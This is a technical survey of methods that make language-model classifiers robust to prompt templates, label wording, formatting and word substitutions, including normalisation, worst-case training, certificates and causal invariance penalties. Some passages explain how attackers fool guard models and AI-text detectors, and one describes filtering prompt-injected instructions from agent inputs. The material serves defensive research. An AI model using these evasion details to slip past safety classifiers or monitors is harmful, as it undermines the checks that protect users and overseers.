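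*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) reordered the answer options. With one example in the prompt, InstructGPT scored 61.0% on a logical deduction task in the usual order, but from 16.0% to 97.0% in other orders. GPT-4's range was 84.3% to 97.3%. Ranges this wide presumably come from choosing the best or worst order for each question separately, so they overstate the effect of any single fixed order. *The Order Effect* (2025) found that newer models are still sensitive to input order on tasks such as judging relevance.

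### Training on many templates

The obvious remedy is to fine-tune the model on many templates. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared several ways of doing this on four models: Qwen3 (0.6 and 8 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others with tasks absent from training, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each dataset had several human-written templates, and the researchers removed those that changed the task. One template for a question about causes includes "What's the best option?", while another begins "Exercise: choose the most plausible alternative."

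They built the training batches (the groups of examples behind each update of the model) in four ways:

- one template per dataset, which is standard practice and served as the baseline
- all templates and examples shuffled together
- every template of an example in the same batch
- many templates in training, but only one in each batch

They also tested two methods that add a term to the loss. PPCL (prompt perturbation consistency learning) is a consistency penalty applied to prompts. It trains on two wordings of the same example and penalises the distance between their output distributions $p$ and $q$:

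$$\lambda_1 \ell_{\text{original}} + \lambda_2 \ell_{\text{reworded}} + \lambda_3\,\mathrm{JS}(p, q)$$

Here each $\ell$ is a cross-entropy, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of $p$ and $q$ from their midpoint. Unlike KL divergence, it doesn't depend on the order of the two outputs. CoIN (contrastive instruction tuning) compares the model's internal activations instead. It trains them to be similar for prompts with the same meaning and dissimilar for prompts that look alike but differ in meaning.

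The main measure was Rouge-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. The table shows the score with the worst template for each test dataset, averaged over datasets:

| Training | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 0.308 | 0.416 | 0.210 | 0.519 |
| All shuffled | 0.406 | 0.485 | 0.310 | 0.458 |
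| All templates of an example in one batch | 0.452 | 0.467 | 0.379 | 0.464 |
| One template per batch | 0.449 | 0.462 | 0.363 | 0.493 |
| PPCL | 0.368 | 0.480 | 0.316 | 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.392 | 0.480 | 0.302 | 0.530 |

Training with one template per batch raised the worst score by 0.141 and 0.153 on the two small models. Five passes over the single-template data raised it by only 0.046 and 0.032, so extra training steps don't explain the gain. On the larger Llama, which was the least sensitive to begin with, every method except CoIN lowered the worst score.

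Sadrieh and Štefánik report that, with every method, a gap of 40–57% of performance remains between the best and worst prompts. Averaged over the four models, their raw scores give a gap of about 56% for single-template training and 40–47% for the other methods. Some of the gap is probably noise. One test dataset has only 56 examples and 15 templates, and the best and worst of 15 noisy scores will differ even if the templates are equally good.

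The same study also measures how often the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the other candidates. This measure is more relevant to classification because many prompted classifiers choose a label by comparing these probabilities. By this measure, using one template per batch raised accuracy with the worst template only from 43.6% to 43.9%, averaged over the four models. The Rouge-L gains may therefore come largely from learning to write answers in the expected form. Sadrieh and Štefánik consider the ranking measure too lenient, since a model can still rank the right answer first by a narrow margin while its written answers change a lot. The measure also left little room for improvement here, because average accuracy was around 50% and guessing would give about 42%.

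### Do templates pull against each other?

To explain why the batches matter, Sadrieh and Štefánik computed the gradient (the direction in which training would move each parameter) separately for each template of an example. The average cosine similarity between two templates' gradients was about 0.54. For 57% of the parameters in the small Llama and 64% of those updated in the large one, at least two templates' gradients had opposite signs. Averaging the gradients cancelled 18–20% of their size. The gradients conflicted most in the earliest layers, which are closest to the wording of the prompt.

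These figures show far more agreement between templates than chance would produce. If five templates each pushed every parameter up or down at random, at least two would disagree on $1 - 2 \times 0.5^5 \approx 94\%$ of the parameters.

Sadrieh and Štefánik conclude that putting every template of an example in the same batch produces competing updates, and that using one template per batch avoids this. The scores support the conclusion only weakly. Averaged over the four models, the two methods have almost the same worst-template score (0.441 and 0.442), and one template per batch scores higher mainly on the best template (0.691 against 0.680). Shuffling everything also mixes templates within a batch, but it has the same average score over all templates as one template per batch (0.599). A more convincing test would remove the conflicting parts of each update and check whether the worst-template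 score improves.

### Why PPCL and CoIN did not transfer

Both methods had their intended effect, but only under the conditions used in training. CoIN's training loss compares activations at the end of the answer. At that position, the similarity between two prompts for the same example exceeded the similarity between different examples by 0.74 to 0.79, compared with at most 0.063 for any other method. At the end of the prompt, before any answer, CoIN's advantage shrank to at most 0.03 on the Qwen models, and on the Llama models it did worse than the best batching method. Activations at the end of the answer already contain the answer, so the model could satisfy the loss by representing it, but a classifier has to choose the label before the answer appears.

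PPCL made outputs more consistent on the training tasks but not on new ones. On unseen examples of the training tasks, the small Llama's divergence between templates at the end of the prompt was 0.109 with single-template training and 0.024 with PPCL. But putting all templates of an example in one batch reduced it to 0.026 without any consistency penalty. On the new tasks, PPCL's divergence was 0.088, the highest of any trained model, while single-template training had the lowest, at 0.070. The single-template model also had the lowest average score, so its consistency was of little use.

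The penalty's small size may be part of the explanation. For a correct label with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 under two templates, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.06, while the two cross-entropies add up to about 0.62. With all three weights set to 1, as in these experiments, most of the pressure to close the gap comes from the cross-entropy losses on the two prompts. On the small Qwen, raising the penalty's weight $\lambda_3$ from 1 to 10 lifted the worst score slightly, from 0.359 to 0.367, but lowered the average from 0.509 to 0.495. At 100, the average dropped to 0.353.

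One exception was CoIN, which had the highest average score on the larger Qwen and the highest score with the worst template on the larger Llama, even though Sadrieh and Štefánik did not tune its settings. Another was PPCL, which on the larger Llama did best on the ranking measure, both on average and with the worst template. The largest models tested have 8 billion parameters, so these methods might still work better on larger ones.

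### Training on a majority vote

Hejabi and colleagues report better results with Flip-Flop Consistency, which needs no labelled examples. The model labels each text under 4 to 15 templates. If more than half of the answers agree, the method trains the model to give that answer under every template. Otherwise, it skips the text. An additional loss pulls the dissenting and less confident outputs towards the average of the most confident majority votes.

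Suppose a guard model gives a message probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 of being harmful under five templates. Swarm distillation, an earlier method that trains the prediction under each template to match the others, moves all five probabilities towards their mean of 0.56. Flip-Flop Consistency uses the majority label, which is "harmful" under three of the five templates, and moves all five towards 1.

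Voting can also raise accuracy. If each template is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of five is right 84% of the time. But errors caused by a shortcut in the text are not independent, so training can spread the majority's error to every template, as it could with Pinneri and Louizos's targets.

On 11 datasets, the method raised agreement between templates by 11.62% on average and the mean F1 score by 8.94%, and reduced the standard deviation of F1 across templates by 3.29%. Swarm distillation raised F1 by only 1.40% and slightly lowered agreement. When Hejabi and colleagues trained on 5 or 10 templates and tested on others, agreement and F1 still improved, and more training templates helped. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, agreement rose in 64 of 80 pairs and F1 rose in 74.

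These findings seem to contradict Sadrieh and Štefánik's, but the two studies asked different questions:

| | Sadrieh and Štefánik | Hejabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels used in training | Correct labels | Majority votes |
| Main test | New tasks | Same datasets as in training |
| Compared with | Ordinary fine-tuning | The model before training, and swarm distillation |
| Spread across templates | Best minus worst | Standard deviation |

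The choice of baseline probably matters most. The small Llama's average Rouge-L score was 0.051 before any fine-tuning and 0.531 after PPCL, so PPCL would also look excellent compared with a model that had not been fine-tuned. The main test matters too, because PPCL reduced disagreement between templates on familiar tasks.

The two studies largely agree that an explicit consistency loss adds little, and that most of the benefit comes from training many templates towards the same answer. When Hejabi and colleagues trained on the majority votes alone, without the loss that aligns outputs, F1 still rose by 8.36% and its standard deviation fell by 3.05%. Sadrieh and Štefánik did not test Flip-Flop Consistency, so whether it would beat their simple batching methods on new tasks is unknown.

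### Changing the form of the answer

A prompt can ask for the same decision as a multiple-choice question, a true-or-false statement, a gap to fill or an open question. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 exam-style questions in all four forms, with three paraphrases of each. A model solved a form if it got at least two of the three paraphrases right. The results for GLM4-9B, an open model, were:

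| Training | Solved in at least one form | Solved in all four | Accuracy in the hardest form |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% | 24.8% |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% | 22.6% |
| 30% of questions in all four forms | 90.2% | 17.8% | 28.4% |
| All questions in all four forms | 92.2% | 19.6% | 32.5% |

The multiple-choice run used as many training examples as the 30% run, so the benefit came from the variety of forms, not extra training. For the 30% run, Liu and colleagues chose the questions on which the untrained model's accuracy varied most between forms. Random selection worked nearly as well on GLM4-9B (17.0% solved in all four forms), and on a Llama model the best random selection did slightly better than the best targeted one.

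Liu and colleagues measure robustness as the share of questions solved in all four forms among those solved in at least one. This share rose from 15.8% to 21.3% with full training, but it reflects differences in difficulty between the forms as well as inconsistency. For example, guessing gets half of the true-or-false statements right, while a gap to fill offers no options to guess from. A model can't solve more questions in all four forms than it solves in the hardest one, so the last column gives the highest share it could reach. The untrained model reached 49% of that maximum and the fully trained one 60%, a real but moderate gain in consistency. Faulty rewrites also lower the scores. Annotators judged that about 92% of a sample preserved the answer.

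All four forms appeared in training, so the main test doesn't show that a model can handle a fifth. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of difficult tasks, full training raised accuracy by about one percentage point on open and multiple-choice questions and by 0.1 points on true-or-false ones. A larger model helped more than training did. GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of the questions in all four forms before this training and 31.1% after full training.

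### Renaming the labels

Organisations often have their own names for categories, such as department names, abbreviations or internal codes. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) tested how much label names matter by renaming 18 labels while keeping the same 1,000 Russian-language requests. The classifier, Ru-Jev, is a 307-million-parameter encoder rather than a prompted language model, but it also reads label names supplied with each request. When the names were ordinary Russian words seen in training, an earlier version chose correctly among five labels 95.6% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 63.3% when the names were English-derived jargon, such as the Russian spelling of "small talk".

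A later version trained with several wordings for many of its labels, including English names spelled in Cyrillic. The table compares the two versions after excluding names that matched training labels or, except for abbreviations, shared their beginnings:

| Label names | Five options | Eighteen options |
|---|---|---|
| English-derived jargon | 55.0% to 78.6% | 32.8% to 47.0% |
| Office slang | 59.5% to 76.1% | 36.9% to 41.9% |
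| Three-letter abbreviations | 42.0% to 36.0% | Not tested |
| Opaque codes | 13.5% to 16.8% | 1.8% to 6.1% |

Guessing among eighteen options gives 5.6% accuracy, so the codes remained unusable. The drop on abbreviations came almost entirely from one label that the newer version chose less often, and the drop disappeared when Beskorovainyi adjusted each label's score by a constant. The same adjustment halved the slang gain with five options but left most of the jargon gain. Beskorovainyi had added the Cyrillic spellings to improve results on jargon, so jargon was not a blind test.

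The two versions also differed in other details of training, but further runs give some evidence that the Cyrillic spellings improved accuracy. Beskorovainyi accidentally trained two more models without the spellings, and their accuracy on jargon with five options was 58.8% to 61.9%, about the same as the old version's. A later run that included the spellings scored about 20 points higher than the accidental run with the same random seed.

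Renaming a label preserves the task only if the model can recover what the new name means. If "K7" and "Q2" stand for billing and delivery, nothing in the names shows which is which, and training on other wordings cannot teach the model what they mean. A developer who must use codes can describe each one in the prompt, or let the model choose among ordinary words and convert its choice to a code afterwards.

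Higher accuracy didn't always mean fewer high-confidence errors. With eighteen jargon labels, the newer version made 109 errors at over 80% confidence per 1,000 requests, compared with 79 for the older version. A guard model that blocks only at high confidence would need a new threshold after its labels are renamed.

### Telling the model what to ignore

Stating a property in the prompt, such as "the order of the options doesn't matter", can "rarely" replace building it into a model, though it would take much less work. This is the conclusion of *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers. For order, the main evidence is *RoToR* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2025), which, according to Rezaee, found that prompting and formatting alone did not make a model ignore order.

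RoToR's main experiments compare an ordinary model with models that have modified attention and position numbering. None of them tests the effect of simply adding an instruction. RoToR internally puts the items of a list into a fixed order, and shuffling the items then made no significant difference to performance. But RoToR also lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 68.3% to 63.2% with the answer options in their original order. Some MMLU questions include "None of the above", which makes sense only as the last option, so reordering is not always a label-preserving edit.

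*Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) comes closer to testing instructions. It gave models many items to label and count, and tried prompts that told them to process every item, suggested working in groups, or had them write their own instructions first. None of these prompts improved accuracy consistently across three models, and large gaps remained between the best and worst order. However, telling a model to process every item is different from telling it that order is irrelevant.

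Rezaee also lists a direct test as an open research question: measure the worst-case disagreement across all orderings of the options, with and without a sentence stating that order doesn't matter. Such a sentence can't guarantee zero disagreement, because the model still reads the options in sequence and its computation depends on their positions. It might still reduce the disagreement enough to be useful, but nobody appears to have measured this.

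Two alternatives remove the dependence on option order completely. One is to average the label probabilities over every order, which takes two runs for two labels but 24 for four. Ru-Jev instead scores each label in a separate pass, so no label's score depends on its position in the list. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of labels, but the model can't compare the options with one another.

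## Normalising the input, training on the worst edit and proving stability

Averaging over every order of the options makes a prompted classifier exactly invariant to order. Training on edited copies lowers disagreement on average but doesn't guarantee invariance. A guard model that withstands 99% of rewordings will probably fail against someone who tries a few hundred. A developer who needs more robustness can convert every text to one standard form, train on the most damaging edit, or prove that no edit on a given list changes the prediction.

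### One standard form

Normalisation uses a program $N$ to map all variants of a text $x$ to the same string, and the classifier receives only $N(x)$. MELD, Li and colleagues' detector of AI-written text, replaces look-alike characters (such as a Cyrillic "а" in an English word), deletes invisible characters and markup, and collapses whitespace.

The guarantee depends on how these steps combine. Let $L_k$ be a change of layout, such as putting a passage into a bulleted list, and let $R_k$ mean "normalise, then apply layout $k$". Li and colleagues rely on the identity

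$$R_k \circ R_j = R_k$$

In other words, applying layout $j$ before normalising doesn't change the result. This holds if $N$ removes everything that $L_j$ adds to a clean text. All the layouts then share one normalised form and get exactly the same score. Unlike in the theory of augmentation, the edits don't have to be reversible, so it doesn't matter that nobody can recover the bold type from the cleaned text.

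The identity is easy to break by accident. Suppose an invisible character precedes the "#" that marks a heading. A program that strips heading markers before deleting invisible characters will miss the marker and output "# Offer", whereas the same heading without the invisible character becomes "Offer". Deleting invisible characters first fixes the problem. Li and colleagues tested 484,396 compositions and found no violations. If those were a representative sample, the true failure rate is below about 1 in 160,000, but an attacker would look for exceptions instead of sampling at random. The guarantee also doesn't cover look-alike characters missing from the program's table.

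Normalisation works on existing classifiers without retraining. Li and colleagues tested this on the 400 human passages from the formatting comparison described earlier, with each detector's threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1%. The table shows the share of human passages that each detector wrongly flagged in its worst format:

| Detector | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|
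| ModernBERT-Detect | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| RoBERTa-ChatGPT | 4.3% | 0.8% |
| MELD | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The increase for RoBERTa-Large amounts to about one passage.

MELD's training also includes a consistency penalty on pairs of differently formatted copies. On a separate set of 186 documents, removing the penalty raised the worst-format false-positive rate from 1.6% to 8.6%. With normalisation switched on, the rate was 0.5% with or without the penalty, so the penalty gave no further benefit for these edits.

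### What normalisation destroys

A classifier can't use information that the program deletes, and in MELD's training data much of that information was a shortcut. The human passages came from LaTeX files and kept their hard line breaks, while the AI rewrites usually didn't. Line-break density alone distinguished the two in 93% of pairs. Randomising the breaks reduced this to 56%. Collapsing whitespace removes the cue altogether, and would also remove the line breaks that reveal a stripped list in the guard-model example.

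The same program would damage the input for other tasks. Collapsing whitespace removes a poem's line breaks and can change what a Python program does. Stripping asterisks turns "a\*b\*c" into "abc". Replacing every Cyrillic look-alike with a Latin letter corrupts ordinary Russian. Even in a spam filter, invisible characters inside words are useful evidence, since few honest senders put them there. A developer can keep that evidence by counting the characters before deleting them and giving the classifier the count as a separate input, but the classifier is then no longer invariant to them.

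### Why paraphrases have no standard form

Normalising wording would require a program that converts every paraphrase of a sentence to the same sentence. Small differences in meaning would then add up along chains of paraphrases, as they did with the loose synonyms earlier.

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) measured how poorly this works for single words. They started with lists of up to eight close neighbours for each of 50,000 words and merged all words connected by a chain of neighbours. One merged class contained 19,122 words (38% of the vocabulary), including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so merging would erase most distinctions among them. Another 24,389 words (49%) had no neighbours, so merging would leave them unchanged. The remaining 13% were in classes that might be useful.

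Asking a language model to rewrite every text in plain English doesn't put the wording into a standard form, because the model will usually rewrite two paraphrases differently. MELD has no standard form for wording either. Its resistance to paraphrase comes from training and isn't guaranteed.

### Training on the worst edit

When no standard form exists, a developer can train against the edit that does the most damage:

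$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \alpha \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \ell\big(f(e(x)),y\big)\Big]$$

The weight $\alpha$ ranges from 0, which is ordinary training, to 1. Suppose a harmful message has ten edited copies, and the guard model gives nine of them a 0.95 probability of being harmful and the tenth only 0.20. The average loss over the copies is 0.21, which looks acceptable, but an attacker would send the tenth copy, which has a loss of 1.61.

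Training on the maximum loss also magnifies errors in the edits. If one of ten copies scores low because the edit made it harmless, averaging gives that mislabelled copy a tenth of the weight, while taking the maximum gives it all the weight. Searching for high loss tends to find such copies, as TextFooler's edits of film reviews showed.

Training alternates between two steps. The first holds the classifier fixed and searches for the edit of each text that raises the loss most. The second trains the classifier on the edited texts. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), which trains a detector of AI-written text, uses a greedy search. It ranks the words by their importance to the prediction and replaces them in that order, stopping as soon as the detector classifies the text as human. It then restores the original words one at a time wherever the text still passes without the replacement. The detector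 trains on the result, or on the most heavily altered version if no version passed.

Repeating the search for the worst edit matters because the classifier changes during training. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) found that searching at each training step improved robustness significantly over earlier methods. Searching only once, before training, is a common shortcut, but it did about as well as adding random edits, which take far less computation.

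Some methods avoid searching through texts. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, train a filter that removes planted instructions from material an AI agent reads. One version shifts the numbers that represent a malicious sentence in whatever direction raises the loss, within a fixed distance of the original. The altered numbers may not correspond to any possible sentence. The other version trains on a language model's paraphrases of the planted instructions and gave somewhat better results. However, Liu and colleagues don't choose these paraphrases for their effect on the filter, so this version is closer to data augmentation than to training on the worst case. In both versions, a higher $\alpha$ makes the agent more secure, but it completes fewer legitimate tasks.

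### Why the search can miss

A text with ten replaceable words and five options for each, including the original word, has $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ versions. One greedy pass that tries each alternative once examines about 40 of these versions. If only one version fools the classifier, 1,000 random guesses have a 0.01% chance of finding it.

Greedy search does better than guessing, but it fails when words interact. Suppose a harmful message scores 0.90. Replacing one word raises the score to 0.93 and replacing another raises it to 0.92, but replacing both lowers it to 0.30. Greedy search keeps only replacements that lower the score, so it never tries the pair. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* therefore uses best-first search, which can return to versions that looked less promising at first.

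*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) makes the distinction formal by defining one quantity for the worst case over all valid edits and another for the worst among at most $K$ candidates that a search returns. Since the candidates are only some of the valid edits,

$$\max_{e \in \text{candidates}} \ell\big(f(e(x)),y\big) \;\le\; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \ell\big(f(e(x)),y\big)$$

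Training can drive the left-hand side to zero while the right-hand side stays large. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) exposed such weaknesses by checking every permitted edit on problems small enough to allow it.

### Proof by interval bounds

A certificate is an upper bound on the loss that any permitted edit can cause. If the bound is low enough, no permitted edit changes the prediction. Jia and colleagues computed such bounds for word substitutions using interval bound propagation, a method from computer vision. They couldn't check every edit individually, because the median film review in their data had $10^{31}$ permitted versions.

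The ten-word text shows how it works. Suppose the network represents each word by two numbers, and the five options at every position are (0.20, 0.50), (0.25, 0.40), (0.30, 0.30), (0.35, 0.20) and (0.40, 0.10). The method first replaces the options with a range for each number, here 0.20 to 0.40 and 0.10 to 0.50. It then passes the ranges through the network layer by layer. For a layer that computes $a^\top x + b$ from inputs between $l$ and $u$, the output lies within $\mu \pm r$, where

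$$\mu = a^\top\frac{l+u}{2} + b, \qquad r = |a|^\top\frac{u-l}{2}$$

If the first layer adds the two numbers, then $\mu = 0.6$ and $r = 0.3$, so each word contributes between 0.3 and 0.9. If the next layer adds up the ten words, the total lies between 3 and 9 for all 9,765,625 versions. A classifier that labels a text harmful when the total exceeds 2.5 therefore labels every version harmful. The proof uses 20 ranges instead of millions of predictions.

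With a threshold of 4 the proof fails, although the classifier is still stable. Each of the five options has two numbers that add up to between 0.5 and 0.7, so the true total never falls below 5. The ranges ignore that a high first number goes with a low second one, so they allow for a word at (0.20, 0.10) that doesn't exist. This slack tends to grow with every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds became too loose to use on BERT.

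Training can reduce the slack. Jia and colleagues used the min-max objective above, but replaced the maximum with its computed upper bound. They also let the network learn word representations whose ranges fit the permitted options closely. These are their results for a small convolutional network on film reviews:

| Training | Accuracy against a search for bad edits | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
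| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Augmentation with four random copies | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two columns, because a search can miss edits that cause errors and a proof can fail even when a text is stable. The columns differ by less than one percentage point for the last network, but for the augmented network the true value could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%.

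Accuracy on unedited reviews fell from 89% to 81%, and training took two to four times as long. But certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the search took over three hours.

### Proof by random substitution

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses randomised smoothing to certify a classifier without examining its layers. The method replaces the words of a text at random, classifies many of the resulting versions and takes a majority vote. The certificate applies to the vote, not to the underlying classifier.

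It works because a text and its edited copy produce mostly the same random versions. Suppose each word has a set of 100 possible random replacements, and the set for any of its synonyms shares 99 of them. If an attacker changes all ten words, the two distributions of random versions still overlap by at least $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$. The vote share of any label can therefore differ by at most $q = 0.096$ between the original and the copy. In the worst case the winning label loses that much and the runner-up gains it, so the prediction is safe if

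$$p_{\text{first}} - p_{\text{second}} > 2q \approx 0.19$$

With two labels, a vote of 60% to 40% is just enough. Ye and colleagues estimate the vote shares from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, such as 1%.

With 69 such words, the overlap falls below one half, and even a unanimous vote cannot prove stability. If each set had five words and shared only four with the set of a synonym, ten words would be too many. If all the options at a position share the same set, every version of the text produces the same vote shares. The smoothed classifier is then exactly invariant, as it would be after normalisation, and loses the same distinctions between words.

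Larger sets overlap more, but they also bring in less suitable words. For a convolutional network on film reviews, Ye and colleagues found:

| Largest set of random replacements | Accuracy on unedited reviews | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 words | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 words | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 words | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Smoothing also worked on BERT, with a proved accuracy of 87.4% on the same reviews. An ordinary BERT scored 91% on unedited reviews but only 20.1% against TextFooler. For a convolutional network on Amazon reviews, the proved accuracy was only 24.9%, compared with 14.0% for interval bounds. SAFER's training lowers accuracy on unedited text, and Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) found in *Balanced Adversarial Training* that it also made models more likely to overlook antonyms.

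### What a certificate assumes

A certificate guarantees that the prediction for one text stays the same under every combination of substitutions from a given list. The prediction can still be wrong, so a guard model can be certified to call a threat harmless whichever listed words are used. Proved accuracy counts only texts whose prediction is both certified and correct. A developer can check correctness on a test set but not on incoming messages.

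The synonym list is the weakest assumption behind these certificates. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, point out that most certified defences assume the attacker uses the defender's list, which no attacker has to do. The certificates from Jia and from Ye also don't cover inserted words, deleted words or rewritten sentences. And if swapping two listed synonyms changes the correct label, the certificate guarantees a mistake on one of the two texts.

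### Certificates since 2025

Recent work on bounds still concerns small networks. Bouri and Saoud limit how fast the output can change as each input number changes. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) also limits how fast that rate can change, but derives this second bound only for LSTMs and convolutional networks, two older designs.

Bouri and colleagues' headline figure is a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on questions sorted by topic. They obtained it by attacking questions that the network had first classified correctly, rather than by proof. The network classified only 63.3% of unedited questions correctly, compared with 72.6% after ordinary training, so it would classify about 57% of all questions correctly under the attack. The older method scores 67.3% in their comparison. Every older method scores below its accuracy on unedited questions, as one would expect if those scores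 were calculated over all questions. If they were, the new method is less robust than the older one.

Researchers have turned to smoothing for large language models because it needs only the model's answers, the reason given in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025). In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) applied it to GPT-3.5, by then an older model. They use a language model to cut the text down to its most informative words. They then generate 1,000 versions with random synonyms, discard those whose meaning seems to have drifted, and take a vote among GPT-3.5's answers to the rest. On average, the certificates covered changes to 1.58 words in film-review sentences and 3.51 words in news articles.

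Even these small numbers depend on a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which stands for how much an edited word can still affect the vote after synonyms have replaced some of the text. If a random version keeps $s$ of $n$ words and the attacker changes $d$, the winning label's lead must exceed

$$2\gamma\left(1 - \binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}\right)$$

Suppose a text has ten words, each random version keeps three of them, and the lead is 0.75. The certificate covers one changed word with $\gamma = 1$, which assumes nothing about the synonyms, and three with $\gamma = 0.5$. The guarantee fails if an attacker finds words that sway the vote more than $\gamma$ allows.

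The certificate also applies to the shortened text rather than the original. Changing one word in the original could alter which words the language model keeps, and so change several words in the shortened version. Wang and colleagues attacked a smoothed version of Vicuna, an open model, with a method that isn't limited to the certified number of words, and the attack still succeeded on 41% of film-review sentences.

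## Penalties that need no edited texts

Most of the methods so far start from edited copies, but some properties are hard to edit. Reversing the sentiment of a long product review without changing anything else is harder for software than deleting bullet points, and no one can say exactly what a 100-word answer would have looked like at 50 words. Yet many datasets record the property itself. A review comes with a star rating, and a program can count the words in an answer.

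Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, showed how to use a record of a property $Z$ that shouldn't affect the classifier. They derive, from assumptions about how the data arose, a statistical pattern that any classifier unaffected by $Z$ must show on unedited texts. Training can then penalize a classifier for departing from that pattern.

### Counterfactual invariance

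The definition uses potential outcomes, a notation from causal inference for what would have happened in different circumstances. Let $X$ be a text and $X(z)$ the text its writer would have produced had $Z$ taken the value $z$, with everything else the same. If $Z$ is sentiment, $X(1)$ is the favourable version of a review and $X(0)$ the unfavourable version. A classifier is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if, with probability 1,

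$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

An edit is an attempt to write a text as it would have read with a different format or wording. Without edits, the data contain only one version of each text, so nobody can directly check whether a classifier meets the definition of invariance.

To find a condition they could check, Veitch and colleagues split the text into three parts according to its causal links with $Z$ and the label $Y$. In shoe reviews, for example, $Y$ could be whether readers vote a review helpful, and $Z$ its sentiment. Information about sizing affects the votes but doesn't depend on sentiment. Exclamation marks depend on sentiment but may not affect the votes. Extra detail can do both, since an enthusiastic buyer may write more and readers find detail helpful. The method doesn't require anyone to identify which words belong to which part.

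A classifier is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output depends only on $X_Z^\perp$, the part of $X$ that $Z$ doesn't affect. Any statistical relation between $X_Z^\perp$ and $Z$ therefore constrains every invariant classifier.

### Whether the text causes the label

In the helpfulness example the text causes the label, because readers vote after reading. Sentiment and helpfulness may still go together for a reason outside the text. For example, people who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothes, and people who buy books may also vote more often. The type of product is then a confounder, meaning a common cause of $Z$ and $Y$. It doesn't connect sentiment to the sizing information, so across the whole dataset $X_Z^\perp$ and $Z$ are independent. An invariant classifier must satisfy

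$$f(X) \perp Z$$

where $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of".

Now suppose that $Y$ is the star rating a reviewer gives a film and $Z$ is the film's genre. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text, so the label causes the text, and predicting the label is called anti-causal prediction. If fans of romantic comedies rate all films more generously than horror fans do, genre and rating go together. The words of praise in $X_Z^\perp$ depend on the rating, so they are also more common in reviews of romantic comedies. This link runs entirely through the rating and disappears among reviews with the same number of stars. The condition is therefore

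$$f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$$

which means independence within each label.

The association can also come from selection. Suppose a website keeps reviews partly for their helpfulness and partly for their sentiment. The text still causes the label, but this selection associates sentiment with everything that makes a review helpful. If the association is purely spurious, meaning that the rest of the text gives no further information about the label once $Z$ and $X_Z^\perp$ are known, an invariant classifier again satisfies the condition within each label.

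| How the data arose | What an invariant classifier must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Text causes label, $Y$ and $Z$ share a cause | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
| Text causes label, selection on $Y$ and $Z$, purely spurious association | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| Label causes text | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |

The causal direction between text and label is often debatable. Eisenstein points out that a writer may have the label in mind while writing, but an annotator has to read the text to choose the label. A guard model's training data can contain both kinds of example. The text causes the label when raters judge messages that users sent, but the label comes first when a developer asks a chatbot for 5,000 harmful messages.

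### The two penalties

Each condition requires certain groups of texts to have the same distribution of outputs. Veitch and colleagues measure the difference with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which finds the function, within a given class of smooth functions, whose average differs most between the two groups. In practice there is no need to search for the function. With a kernel $k$, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical outputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, the squared discrepancy between outputs $a$ from one group and $b$ from the other is

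$$\mathbb{E}\,k(a,a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(b,b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b)$$

where $a'$ and $b'$ are second, independent draws from the same groups.

Suppose a guard model scores every text in one group 0.5, and in the other group scores half the texts 0.1 and half 0.9. Both groups average 0.5, so comparing averages does not show the difference. With the kernel $e^{-(a-b)^2/0.32}$, the squared maximum mean discrepancy is $1 + 0.568 - 1.213 = 0.355$.

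For binary $Y$ and $Z$, the marginal penalty compares all texts with $Z=0$ and all texts with $Z=1$:

$$\text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z=0),\; P(f(X) \mid Z=1)\big)$$

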